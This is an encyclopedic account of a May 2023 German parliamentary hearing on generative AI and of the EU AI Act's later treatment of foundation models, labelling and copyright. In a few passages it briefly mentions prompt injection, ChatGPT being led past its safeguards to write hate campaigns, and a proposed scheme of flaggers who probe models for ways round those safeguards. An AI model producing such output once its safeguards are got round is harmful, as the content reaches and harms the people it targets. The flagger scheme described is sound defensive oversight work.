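# The Bundestag Digital Committee's 2023 Hearing on Generative AI

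## Who was invited on 24 May 2023 and what they were asked

On 24 May 2023 the Committee on Digital Affairs of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, held a public hearing on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a regulation that would apply in every member state. Eight outside experts and two federal officials made short statements and then answered members' questions for a little over an hour. The main record is the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), a 27-page verbatim transcript. Most of the guests had also sent in written statements.

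### The committee and its procedure

A Bundestag committee holds a hearing to inform itself. The parliamentary groups (members of one party or of allied parties) propose experts, the committee publishes whatever they send in, and nobody votes at the end. The Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2023), the agenda notice of 3 May, lists generative AI as the only item, with no bill or motion attached.

The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, had the power to pass or block the AI Act. The Bundestag can only press the German government on how it negotiates in the Council, if need be with a formal opinion under Article 23 of the constitution. One committee takes the lead on each such file. Tabea Rößner, the Green member who chaired the Digital Committee, told the guests that her committee had the lead on the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48.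 Sitzung* (2023) shows that it was also the lead committee on a motion about the Act that November, with the Legal Affairs Committee in an advisory role. The Digital Committee's members would therefore prepare any position the Bundestag took. Rößner announced that they would return to the subject two meetings later, with a government report and a guest from the European Commission.

The Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment had already held a public expert discussion of ChatGPT on 26 April, drawing on a background report by the parliament's own technology assessment office. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, spoke both there and at the Digital Committee's hearing in May. In April she had proposed a task force on AI education that would train teachers widely and reach the rest of society through them. In May she widened this into a call for a new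 unit across all ministries to monitor and steer the development of generative AI.

The hearing ran from 14:30 to 16:34 and was broadcast live, with interpretation between German and English. Four guests attended in person and six joined by video, one of them from New York. Each expert had five minutes for an opening statement, and each official had three. The parliamentary groups then took turns in order of size. Each group had five minutes in the first round and three in the second, including the time for answers. Joana Cotar, who belonged to no group, had a turn only in the first round.

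The two rounds totalled 53 minutes for thirteen turns, which is little time for such a large subject. When Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether the draft AI Act dealt adequately with a list of IT security risks, from prompt injection to AI-written malware, the answer was five sentences long. The written statements are a better source for detail.

### The guests

The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP governed together at the time. The conservative CDU/CSU was the largest opposition group, and the right-wing AfD and the Left were also in opposition. Footnotes in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023) record who proposed each guest.

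| Guest | Post in May 2023 | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Andrulis | Founder and chief executive of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of large language models | CDU/CSU |
| Doris Weßels | Professor of business informatics, Kiel University of Applied Sciences | CDU/CSU |
| Christian Kellermann | HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences; senior researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | SPD |
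| Sandra Wachter | Professor of technology and regulation, Oxford Internet Institute | SPD |
| Natali Helberger | Professor of law and digital technology, University of Amsterdam | Greens |
| Rasmus Rothe | Chair of the German AI Association; co-founder of the AI company Merantix | FDP |
| Catelijne Muller | Co-founder and president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI | The Left |
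| Philipp Hacker | Professor of law and ethics of the digital society, European University Viadrina | The chair |
| Ulrich Kelber | Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information | The committee |
| Gerhard Schabhüser | Vice-president of the Federal Office for Information Security | The committee |

The AfD proposed none of the listed guests, and the list gives no reason. The surviving version is a second revision from the day before the hearing, so an earlier one may have differed.

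Some of the guests had ties to the AI Act. Hacker told the members that he had advised the European Parliament and that ideas from a working paper he had co-written in January had found their way into its draft. Muller had already spoken at the committee's hearing on the Act, and ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller addresses the German Bundestag* describes this as her second appearance there. Andrulis and Rothe ran companies that the Act would affect.

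Who nominated the experts affected who got to speak. In the first round, every group that had a nominee put its opening question to that nominee. But over the two rounds every group except the SPD questioned Hacker, perhaps because the chair rather than a group had chosen him. Nobody asked Kelber, the data protection commissioner, anything, so he spoke only in his three-minute opening.

The annex to the Bundestag's transcript lists eight written statements, six from the experts and two from the officials. It lists none from Rothe or Wachter, so their views at this hearing are recorded only in their spoken remarks. The statements vary widely in coverage. Only Hacker's *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023) answers all eighteen of the committee's questions. Helberger's *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog* (2023) addresses ten, two of them only by referring to her first answer. Weßels's *Stellungnahme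 für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023) keeps to questions 11 to 16 and refers the members to her April statement for much of the rest. Andrulis's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis* answers questions 13 to 16, which are mostly about European competitiveness. Kellermann's *Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales* (2023) is a short essay on jobs that does not follow the numbering. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), Kelber declines four questions, on labelling law and on the economy, as outside his remit.

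### The eighteen questions

The committee had sent the experts a joint questionnaire, the Bundestag's *List of questions* (2023), dated 2 May. Its largest themes are regulation and industrial policy, with four questions each.

On regulation, the committee asked how generative AI should fit into the AI Act (question 1). It also asked whether classes of risk suit the technology, or whether a check for "systemic" risks like the one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would suit it better (5). Other questions were what developers should have to tell the firms that build on their models (14) and whether all generative AI should count as high-risk (18). The AI Act's high-risk class covers uses, such as recruitment or medicine, that are legal but carry the heaviest duties.

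The industrial questions reflected a worry about dependence on foreign AI. According to question 13, almost three-quarters of the major AI models came from the United States and a further fifteen per cent from China. The committee asked what Germany could do about that, what European projects existed (15), where the economy was heading (9), and whether the state should help pay for computing infrastructure (11). Question 11 included a price of 300 million euros, a figure from the German AI Association, whose chair was among the guests.

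Two questions dealt with labelling AI-generated content (4 and 7). One covered the formation of public opinion, copyright, and the pay of journalists and artists (6). Two concerned values, namely what happens when systems from undemocratic states reach European users (3) and at what point regulating for values turns AI into "artificial ideology" (12). The remaining five covered work (2), the protection of minors (8), an open letter on AI risk (10), the next stages of the technology (16), and how benefits and burdens fall across social groups and between the global North and South (17).

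At the hearing, members did not ask three of the eighteen questions (8, 10 and 16). Question 10 concerned the letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. No member mentioned the letter, probably the most famous AI document of that spring, but Kelber answered the question in writing. No member asked about minors either, but Muller raised the subject herself, with the case of a Snapchat chatbot that had tried to persuade a Dutch child to meet at Amsterdam's central station. Members touched on two more questions in passing. Parsa Marvi of the SPD asked how a society might negotiate the values of a "democratic" generative AI, which is close to question 12, and later asked about badly paid workers abroad who sift traumatic content for OpenAI, which is part of question 17.

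Members also asked their own questions. Domscheit-Berg asked how the AI Act would treat AI used in the security agencies. The government had refused to give her any information about that AI. Her colleague Petra Sitte asked whether a company could avoid the Act's rules by calling a public chatbot a research prototype.

### The AI Act in May 2023

Three versions of the AI Act were under discussion, and they differed on generative AI. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, with no rules specifically for generative AI. Its draft classified AI systems by their purpose, so software that screens job applicants is high-risk and a spam filter is not. A model that can do either does not fit this scheme. Helberger said such models differ from the systems the Act's drafters originally had in mind in that their developers build them for no particular purpose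 and their downstream uses are far more numerous and unpredictable.

The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and dealt with the problem under the heading of general-purpose AI. Muller explained in her *Stellungnahme* that a new Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as parts of them. Coverage therefore depended on a system's possible use instead of its intended use. The Commission was to decide later exactly what the providers of such systems would have to do.

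The European Parliament was the last of the three EU institutions to act. On 11 May 2023, thirteen days before the hearing, its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties voted by a large majority for a text with separate duties for "foundation models" in a new Article 28b, and some extra duties for generative AI. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-June. The three institutions would then negotiate a common version, a process known as a trilogue, and Hacker expected no final draft before the end of 2023.

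Timing explains some of the unevenness in the experts' answers. The committee's questions predate the Parliament's compromise text, dated 9 May. Weßels counted 144 pages in that text and found its structure hard to follow. She, Hacker and Kelber dated their statements 22 May, so they had less than two weeks to work with the text.

### Three rival terms

Question 1 asked the experts what they thought of the distinctions "within generative AI" between general-purpose AI and foundation models. The wording makes generative AI the broad category and the other two its subdivisions. Muller reversed this in her opening statement. She described general-purpose AI as AI that people can use for many different purposes, and foundation models as the very large recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. "Generative", she said, describes a function, usually one added to a foundation model, that lets it produce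 content. In her written statement, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), Muller read the Parliament's text the same way, with foundation models as a subset of general-purpose AI. She then stopped separating the terms and wrote "GPAI/GenAI/FM" throughout.

Her scheme was the clearest offered that day, but the others did not share it. BfDI head Kelber described general-purpose AI as built on foundation models. Wachter described generative AI as the product that firms make from a foundation model. Andrulis used "generative" most broadly, to cover every kind of prediction and therefore, he argued, everything that counts as intelligence.

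Hacker wanted to drop the term "general-purpose AI system", which he found "inherently vague". He said computer scientists rarely used it but did use "foundation model". The Parliament had defined a foundation model as an AI system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Hacker explained that a program that can only tell people from dogs in pictures falls outside this definition, while GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous fall inside it because they can summarise, complete and write text. The Council's definition of a general-purpose AI system supports his complaint. It covered any system that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation. Read literally, that includes much ordinary software that nobody at the hearing was worried about.

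Helberger doubted that the distinction helped, because the Parliament's draft hardly used it. She noted that, outside the definitions, the draft dealt with general-purpose AI in substance only once, in Article 28, and she could not see what it added there. Kelber thought it could make sense to treat foundation models separately. Data protection law already distinguishes the party that decides why data are processed from the party that processes them on its behalf, so that each has duties it can meet. He saw room for a similar split along the chain from model developer to user. Weßels asked about the boundary between generative and "general" AI. She argued that without a precise one, it was unclear why generative systems should carry the additional duties at all.

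The final AI Act of 2024 did not adopt Hacker's preferred term and instead regulates "general-purpose AI models". However, it defines them by their generality and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it mentions training on large amounts of data, which is close to what the Parliament had meant by a foundation model.

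## Whether the AI Act should regulate the model or its use

Every system that met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model came under Article 28b of its draft, and most of the legal argument at the hearing was about that article. Muller went through its duties one by one in her written statement and welcomed them. The developer of a foundation model would have had to:

- show, through testing and with the help of independent experts, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained;
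- use only training data that it had checked for suitable sources and for bias;
- keep performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity at an appropriate level for as long as the model was in use;
- reduce and log energy consumption, once EU standards for this existed;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for firms building on the model, and keep the documentation ready for the authorities for ten years;
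- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to make clear to users that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

These duties applied regardless of how anyone used the model, whereas the rest of the Act regulated AI according to its purpose. Hacker objected above all to the duty to assess and reduce risks, which he called "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se". He, Andrulis and Rothe all argued, in much the same way, that a model's risk comes from its use and that its developer cannot foresee every use. Much of the cost of trying to do so is fixed, they said, so small firms would drop out and Google and Microsoft would keep the market. Muller, Wachter and Helberger each disputed a different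 part of this argument.

### Does the risk come from the use?

Rothe told the committee that only the purpose for which a model is used is good or bad. He said he had used a model the weekend before to write a birthday card, and that the same model could be used to spread fake news during the next American election. Andrulis said the draft Act sometimes read as if computer manufacturers had to answer for the nasty letters people can write on their computers. He said his firm could neither predict nor control what its customers, who included some of Europe's largest companies, did with its models.

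Hacker compared AI models to screws, which have to meet strict aerospace standards if they are for a spaceship but not if they are sold in a hardware store. The comparison comes from *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, the working paper behind much of his testimony. In it, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that formal risk management should begin only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose.

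Wachter thought foundation models were risky wherever people used them, because problems with bias, data protection and explainability come with the technology. She compared the value chain to pottery. One person supplies the clay, another makes a vase or an ashtray from it, and a third buys the result. If the clay is poisonous, the vase will be too. But the potter makes the design decisions and sells to the public, including children, so Wachter wanted stronger protection at that stage. The buyer can put flowers in the vase or throw it at someone's head. She said all three should be liable.

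The screw and the clay differ in who can fix the fault. A spaceship builder who finds an ordinary screw too weak can buy a better one. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a biased model can work against the bias, but it did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect them. Muller added that the field was moving towards a few very large models, so one flaw could spread into countless products.

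Hacker agreed with Wachter that someone should test the model itself for discrimination. He wanted developers to check their training data because biased output is wrong "even on birthday cards", and he suggested balancing the data by copying texts about nurses and doctors with the sexes swapped. But he rejected a duty on the supplier to think through every possible use of the model.

Andrulis's comparison to a computer is the weakest of the comparisons. A computer manufacturer never sees the letters, but a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Andrulis himself complained that American providers were forcing customers to buy access this way. His analogy suits a developer that lets customers run its model themselves.

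### Can a developer foresee the uses?

Hacker spoke of a million possible applications and saw little sense in working through them all in advance. In his written testimony, he said the Council's text would require a developer to analyse the risks to health, safety and every fundamental right for each high-risk use on the Act's lists, and then plan countermeasures. Much of this would be guesswork, because the right countermeasures depend on products that do not exist yet, and many of them never would.

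Muller told the Bundestag committee that OpenAI had itself described GPT-4's risks quite well, and that it was not difficult to work out the consequences for the Act's high-risk areas. A model that hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact) is a poor choice for medical diagnosis, and a biased one is a poor choice for recruitment. A model that drifts into strange conversations should not become a chatbot for children.

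Muller proposed borrowing "reasonably foreseeable use" from EU product safety law. A model would count as high-risk if its developer could reasonably expect it to end up in high-risk products, but uses that nobody could have expected would not count. She also went through the draft's high-risk requirements article by article and found very few that a developer could not meet without knowing the model's use. One was a rule that two people must confirm certain results. There were also requirements that only the developer could meet. For example, a firm downstream cannot add logging functions to a model that has none.

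Her check did not cover whether the requirements were technically achievable. She addressed that separately at the hearing, saying that if engineers could not build a car with brakes, people would scrap the car rather than do without the brakes.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants an exemption because compliance is impossible. It is a less good defence of Article 28b, because it is clear whether a brake stops a car but hard to say when a developer has done enough about foreseeable risks to democracy. Still, Muller's reply partly weakens Hacker's argument. Hacker based his description of a developer working through every conceivable high-risk use on the Council's text, while the Parliament's text covered only reasonably foreseeable risks.

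Helberger agreed that many risks were unforeseeable but drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that if risks appear only after release, someone has to keep checking for them then. Article 28b confined the developer's assessment to the development phase. She suggested the Digital Services Act, with its recurring risk assessments for very large platforms, as a possible template. She also wanted researchers, journalists, civil society and regulators to be able to examine the models, rather than developers alone. Leading developers' terms of use forbade the reverse engineering and data scraping that this can require, so she wanted a mandatory exception for research.

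Helberger and Hacker disagreed most about the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Parliament's draft required for high-risk systems. Helberger saw good arguments for extending it to foundation models, perhaps only those with more than a certain number of users. Hacker thought it misguided even for high-risk systems, because fundamental rights bind the state and, with some exceptions, not private companies. He did want regulators or specialised NGOs to study the systemic risks of foundation models, since he thought developers were badly placed to do so.

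### Who can afford the rules?

Hacker warned of a "duopoly" of Google and Microsoft, which could easily afford costs that would put a small European firm out of business. He also feared that companies would keep useful products out of the EU. Google's chatbot Bard was available in 180 countries, but not there. Andrulis said that Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros, about a thousandth of OpenAI's capital. He said a small firm would need to have or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety to assess the risks listed in Article 28b. He added that customers were raising the rules in contract negotiations long before any of them applied.

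Muller cited OpenAI's call for legal guardrails as a sign that even the developers saw a need for them. Andrulis was not surprised that rich companies from outside Europe were calling for strict regulation, since they had many lawyers to deal with it. Both could be right, so OpenAI's call is not much evidence for either side.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked Andrulis or Rothe to estimate the costs. According to the Bundestag transcript, Rothe replied that nobody knew them because the requirements kept changing, and that the bigger problem was investors who preferred the legal certainty of the United States. The economic case against Article 28b therefore lacked a cost estimate, though Hacker said similar effects on competition were already established for the EU's data protection regulation.

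Muller argued that power would concentrate among developers even if the law asked less of them. When a model ends up in a medical product, somebody has to meet the high-risk requirements. Any work the developer is spared passes to the firm downstream, which is often small and may lack the technical means to do it. That firm then depends on the developer.

Helberger already saw this happening in contracts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told its customers not to rely on the service and accepted no liability if they did. OpenAI forbade its customers to use its output to develop competing models. Article 28a of the Parliament's draft was a rule against unfair contract terms, but it covered only high-risk AI, and Helberger suggested extending it to foundation models.

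These experts all worried about market concentration, but they had different small firms in mind. Hacker, Andrulis and Rothe were thinking mainly of European model developers, and Andrulis counted only one in Europe with models of comparable size, his own. Muller and Helberger meant the firms that buy access to a model. There are far more of those, which is a reason to put the work of compliance on the developer, though that does not help a country that also wants a developer of its own.

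### Hacker's three layers and Rothe's private inspectors

Hacker wanted to give each duty to whoever could fulfil it. Minimum standards would apply to all models: existing law on data protection, discrimination and product liability, plus transparency, checks on training data, cybersecurity, sustainability and some moderation of harmful output. Risk management would apply only to specific high-risk uses. Firms along the value chain would have rights to information from one another, because none of them normally knows enough to comply alone.

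The information rights are the most original part. A firm that adapts a general model for hospitals cannot assess the risks without facts about the model. The developer may regard these facts as trade secrets and fear that the firm is really a competitor. Hacker and colleagues would compel the developer to cooperate, with safeguards borrowed from American rules on disclosing documents before a civil trial. The firms could sign confidentiality agreements, and a court could back these with orders that protect particular secrets. The firms would be jointly liable to injured people, who could claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms would then divide it among themselves. A developer would not be liable for anything beyond its influence over the model.

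Hacker told Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU that the Parliament's draft was already moving in this direction but still put risk management in the wrong place. The information rights drew little opposition. Helberger wanted a binding duty to cooperate, which Article 28b lacked, and Andrulis wrote that companies using AI in high-risk areas needed transparency about the provider's methods. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) agreed with Hacker on the overall structure. In its written answers, the BSI (2023) called for regulation based on risk and application, and its vice-president Schabhüser told the members to regulate a little at the level of the model and the rest by use.

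Rothe wanted less legislation. He said AI changed too fast for it and cited the differences between the three drafts as proof. He proposed self-certification and private bodies that would approve models, a "TÜV for AI", named after the German companies that inspect cars. For high-security applications, he suggested expert review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. He wanted the rules themselves to be almost mathematical, with a metric for fairness, for example.

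Helberger doubted such formulas. She wrote that computer scientists often measure media diversity as variance, while the legal concept can include giving marginalised voices more prominence. Schabhüser said that certification and auditing still needed basic research. Rothe's inspectors would therefore have had no test to apply, whereas car inspectors follow rules set by the state. To address the problem of speed, Hacker pointed to EU financial law, where the legislature passes a framework and the Commission fills in technical rules that it can change quickly. Firms that followed such standards would know they were safe and could insure themselves.

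### Checks before release, prototypes and calls to wait

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether public authorities should check high-risk systems and foundation models before their release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just made a similar suggestion to the US Senate. Muller said yes, pointing out that the draft let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, except in biometrics. She wanted a third party to do it instead.

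Petra Sitte asked about a possible loophole for research prototypes. The draft exempted AI developed solely for scientific research, and she pointed out that ChatGPT was both a prototype and open to the public. Muller replied that scientific freedom has limits and that society is not a free testing ground, but she did not say how the exemption would apply. Hacker had argued in writing that a system released to the public probably no longer has research as its "sole purpose" and so would not be exempt. He saw a drawback in this, because it would also apply to open-source projects such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came out of research at a Munich university.

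Schön asked whether the EU should start the Act again because of generative AI or pass it largely unchanged. Hacker recommended neither. He said that data protection and discrimination law already applied and that rules against fake news and hate speech were urgent, but that risk management could wait for talks with the United States, Japan and Canada in the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries had just begun. Funke-Kaiser asked whether he meant that the EU should slow down. Hacker said the talks need not take long and would fit into the months before a final draft. The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October.

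Question 10 concerned the moratorium proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Of the outside experts, only Hacker answered it in writing. He thought a moratorium could be a good idea if it included all the relevant players and, probably, if it lasted long enough to produce meaningful regulation. He considered the first condition unrealistic given Russia, China and the competition among Western companies. He thought the second failed because governments disagreed too much about the rules to settle them in six months. Even a moratorium led by the West, in his view, would leave open what would happen when other countries carried on and their unsafe systems reached Western users.

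He was right about the six months, as the AI Act took another fourteen months to enter into force. Andrulis did not mention the letter, but wrote that Europe could not stop or slow AI development, only shape it to some extent. Muller came closest to the letter when she told members that society could wait to use these systems until someone had improved them and dealt with their risks, but she did not call for a halt to training.

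### What became law

In November 2023 the German government sided with the critics in a joint paper with France and Italy. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology as such. The German AI Association (2023), which Rothe had chaired at the time of the hearing, described their position as "mandatory self-regulation" for developers of foundation models, whereas the Parliament wanted obligations for all of them. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first. Hacker had started from the same premise in May but wanted binding minimum standards, so the governments' paper was closer to Rothe's position.

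It did not prevail. On 8 December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for models. In his first reaction, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the deal "extremely important" but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source. The final Act of 2024 spreads the duties over all three of his layers:

| Duty | Article | Who has it | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
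| Technical documentation for regulators, including energy use | 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for most open-source ones | Minimum standards |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | 53 | Developers of all general-purpose models | Minimum standards |
| Model testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Extra standards for the largest models |
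| Risk management for a high-risk use | 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | High-risk uses |
| Information for firms that build on the model | 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for most open-source ones | Value chain |
| Written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | 25 | Both parties | Value chain |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add other models to this category, partly based on how many users they have. Tabea Rößner had asked Helberger about a similar user threshold, the 45 million EU users at which the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin, and Helberger had favoured graded duties that did not exempt small developers entirely. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value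 chain", the concern Wachter had raised with her image of poisoned clay.

The Act thus follows Hacker's position for most developers, but not for the largest. A firm with Aleph Alpha's resources in 2023 would have had to document its models but not to manage their risks to democracy. The Act requires the incident reporting after release that Helberger wanted, but it gives researchers no general right of access and offers only voluntary template contracts instead of a ban on unfair terms. It does not include the checks before release that Domscheit-Berg and Muller wanted. No authority has to approve a model, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. The loophole Sitte raised is narrower, because the exemption for prototypes ends when a developer puts the model on the market.

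The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, so some self-regulation remains alongside the binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

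The Act set a later date, August 2026, for most duties on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal left the duties on models in place.

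## Disinformation, labelling, copyright and personal data

Hacker did not want to postpone the rules against fake news and hate speech. He thought the Digital Services Act (DSA) did not cover the companies whose models were now producing such content.

### The gap in the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which store or pass on what other people write. A social network, for example, must let users report illegal posts and must act on the reports. In *Stellungnahme*, the German version of his testimony, Hacker (2023) pointed out that a firm like OpenAI is not an intermediary, because its model produces the content itself. The DSA does apply once somebody posts the result on Facebook or Twitter, but he told the members that by then it is too late. He cited experiments in which ChatGPT, despite its safeguards, had written hate campaigns and the code for spreading them.

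Hacker found the safeguards against illegal output in the Parliament's draft too vague. He wanted to borrow the DSA's own procedure:

1. NGOs, skilled volunteers or perhaps a public authority register as "trusted flaggers". Under the DSA, these are bodies whose reports a platform must handle first.
2. The flaggers try out prompts on a model and search the internet for tricks that get round its safeguards.
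3. If a prompt produces instructions for a biological weapon, say, or illegal hate speech, the flagger sends the prompt and the output to a contact point, which forwards them to the developer or the firm running the model.
4. The developer must deal with this report before others and change the model, or block the output, so that the prompt no longer works.

Ordinary users could send reports too, and models with very many users would also face audits. Rößner asked what Germany could do on its own in the meantime. Hacker suggested a "NetzDG 2.0" that would apply until the EU had amended the DSA. The name refers to the 2017 German law that made social networks delete illegal posts quickly.

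The scheme suits a model that runs on its developer's servers. It would do much less about an open model such as Stable Diffusion, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. It also works better for weapons instructions than for fake news, because a lot of disinformation is legal and a flagger who gets a model to write a false news story has shown only the model's general ability to write news stories.

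Neither the stopgap nor the amendment was adopted. Germany repealed most of the 2017 law in May 2024, when the DSA replaced it, and passed no version for AI models. The AI Act partly overlaps with these proposals by requiring testing of the largest models and incident reporting, but it does not include trusted flaggers.

The DSA has been applied to generative AI mainly through chatbots built into large platforms, a possibility Rößner had raised. Microsoft had built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing, which already counted as a very large service under the DSA, so Microsoft would have to assess Bing's risks every year. Helberger hoped that these assessments would reveal something about the models, but did not want to leave risk assessment to Microsoft and Google. In March 2024 the Commission asked the providers of Bing and several other large services how they were handling the risks of generative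 AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the platform X over sexualised deepfakes from its built-in chatbot, Grok.

Rößner also asked whether foundation models could acquire *Meinungsmacht*, the term in German media law for power over public opinion. Helberger said that the models could not, but the companies behind them possibly could, through alliances with the owners of search engines and social networks. In her written answers she added that people might stop searching and accept the one answer a chatbot gives them, and that synthetic content could crowd out journalism, where much of the fact-checking happens. She wanted authorities to watch for this under media concentration law, and was very wary of dealing with it in the European Media Freedom Act, then under negotiation. That act, passed in 2024, barely touches the subject, though it requires news outlets that want its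 protection against removal by large platforms to declare that they do not publish AI content without human review.

### Three cases for a label

Nearly everyone who spoke about labelling at the hearing favoured it. Weßels wanted a clear duty to label, but would have accepted a voluntary commitment by the industry. Funke-Kaiser asked Hacker how a graduated duty would work, and Hacker's spoken and written answers can be summarised as three cases.

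Hacker saw no reason for a label when a parent uses a chatbot for a child's birthday card, since nobody is interested and it is nobody's business. If Adidas creates a design with Stable Diffusion, he wanted the company to have to disclose it, although he conceded that buyers gain little from knowing. He thought disclosure mattered far more in journalism, research and education, where readers can take it as a warning to check the facts. Even so, he wanted to start by requiring labels from all professional users and make exceptions after seeing how people responded.

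The third case is a video that a private person posts on social media, on which he gave two answers two days apart. In writing, he would consider a duty to label such videos only if detection tools became reliable enough, because malicious users would otherwise ignore it. At the hearing, he called for the duty, backed by fines, because detection was unreliable and a tool might give only a 60 per cent probability that a video was fake. Both answers make sense. If people cannot tell whether a video is fake, they need a label most, but an authority will also struggle to prove that one is missing.

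### Watermarks, detectors and people who cheat

A watermark is a pattern that the developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it. A detector looks for statistical traces of AI in a text or picture, whether or not it has a watermark. The BSI, the federal IT security office, wrote that no fully reliable technology of either kind existed for text. Detectors did poorly on short texts and on texts in languages other than English, and anyone could edit the output, even automatically, to remove the traces. The BSI still wanted developers to use watermarks because they make misuse harder. It also wanted selected researchers or public bodies to have confidential access to the parameters of important models to build better detectors.

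Kelber, the data protection commissioner, was more sceptical. In the BfDI statement he argued that a simple duty to label media made mainly by AI would catch many of the relevant cases, since reputable outlets were already labelling voluntarily. Technical tools would help only where people deliberately omit the label, as with propaganda, but the tools are weakest in those cases. Watermarks need the cooperation of the model's provider, and powerful open models were already appearing. Detectors have to keep improving as the models do. A fake can also do its damage within hours, even if someone exposes it the next day.

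He also considered the reverse approach, in which cameras sign genuine photographs. If each camera had its own signature, every picture would be traceable to the camera's owner, which could be disastrous for a whistleblower or dissident. If all cameras of one make shared a key, anyone who obtained a leaked copy could sign AI images as real. The BSI was more favourable to signing text, noting that people can already sign their own writing cryptographically, as they do with email.

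Schabhüser, the BSI's vice-president, told the members that citizens needed tools that score how likely something is to have come from an AI. Kelber doubted people would make much use of a bare number, and put public education first.

In response to the complaint that people can remove watermarks, Wachter said that a law isn't bad just because some people will always break it. If removing a watermark were illegal, fewer people would do it. The idea has a precedent in EU copyright law, which has banned the removal of digital rights information since 2001. But such a ban would do nothing about models that never add a watermark, or about propagandists outside the EU.

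### What Article 50 requires

The final AI Act deals with labelling in Article 50, which divides the work between two parties. The provider of a generative system must mark its output in a machine-readable way. The professional user must visibly disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. The same goes for AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Hacker's three cases come out as follows:

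| Case | Hacker in May 2023 | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Private birthday card | No label | Machine-readable mark by the provider, no visible label |
| Adidas design | Visible label, at least at first | Machine-readable mark by the provider, normally no visible label |
| Video on social media | Visible label, with fines | Machine-readable mark by the provider; visible label if it is a deepfake and the user is acting professionally |

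The Act thus requires less of companies than Hacker proposed, and it does not require private individuals to label the deepfakes they post, which was the case that worried him most. The DSA partly fills this gap by listing prominent deepfake labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. Hacker also thought disclosure was crucial in journalism, but the Act requires no label on AI text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not ban removing a watermark.

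Hacker did not expect a labelling rule in the Act to take effect before 2024 or 2025, and recommended a quick German law for the interim. Germany did not pass one, and Article 50 began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published a regulation amending the Act's timetable. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, while new systems had to do so from August. Content already in circulation before August can stay unmarked, though COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission recommends marking it where feasible.

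Companies still have some choice in how they comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a code that they may sign. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the code as generally requiring several layers of marking, presumably because the BSI's point about any single mark still holds. The firm also reports that the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is as high as the one for breaking the duties on models. On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) also approved the text of guidelines on Article 50, but they will apply only once they are formally adopted in all EU languages.

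### The copyright opt-out

AI developers train their models on enormous numbers of other people's texts and pictures. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated search for patterns. Rights holders can opt out under Article 4(3) by reserving their rights. Under German law, a reservation for online works is valid only if it is machine-readable. Rights holders cannot opt out of the separate exception for research organisations.

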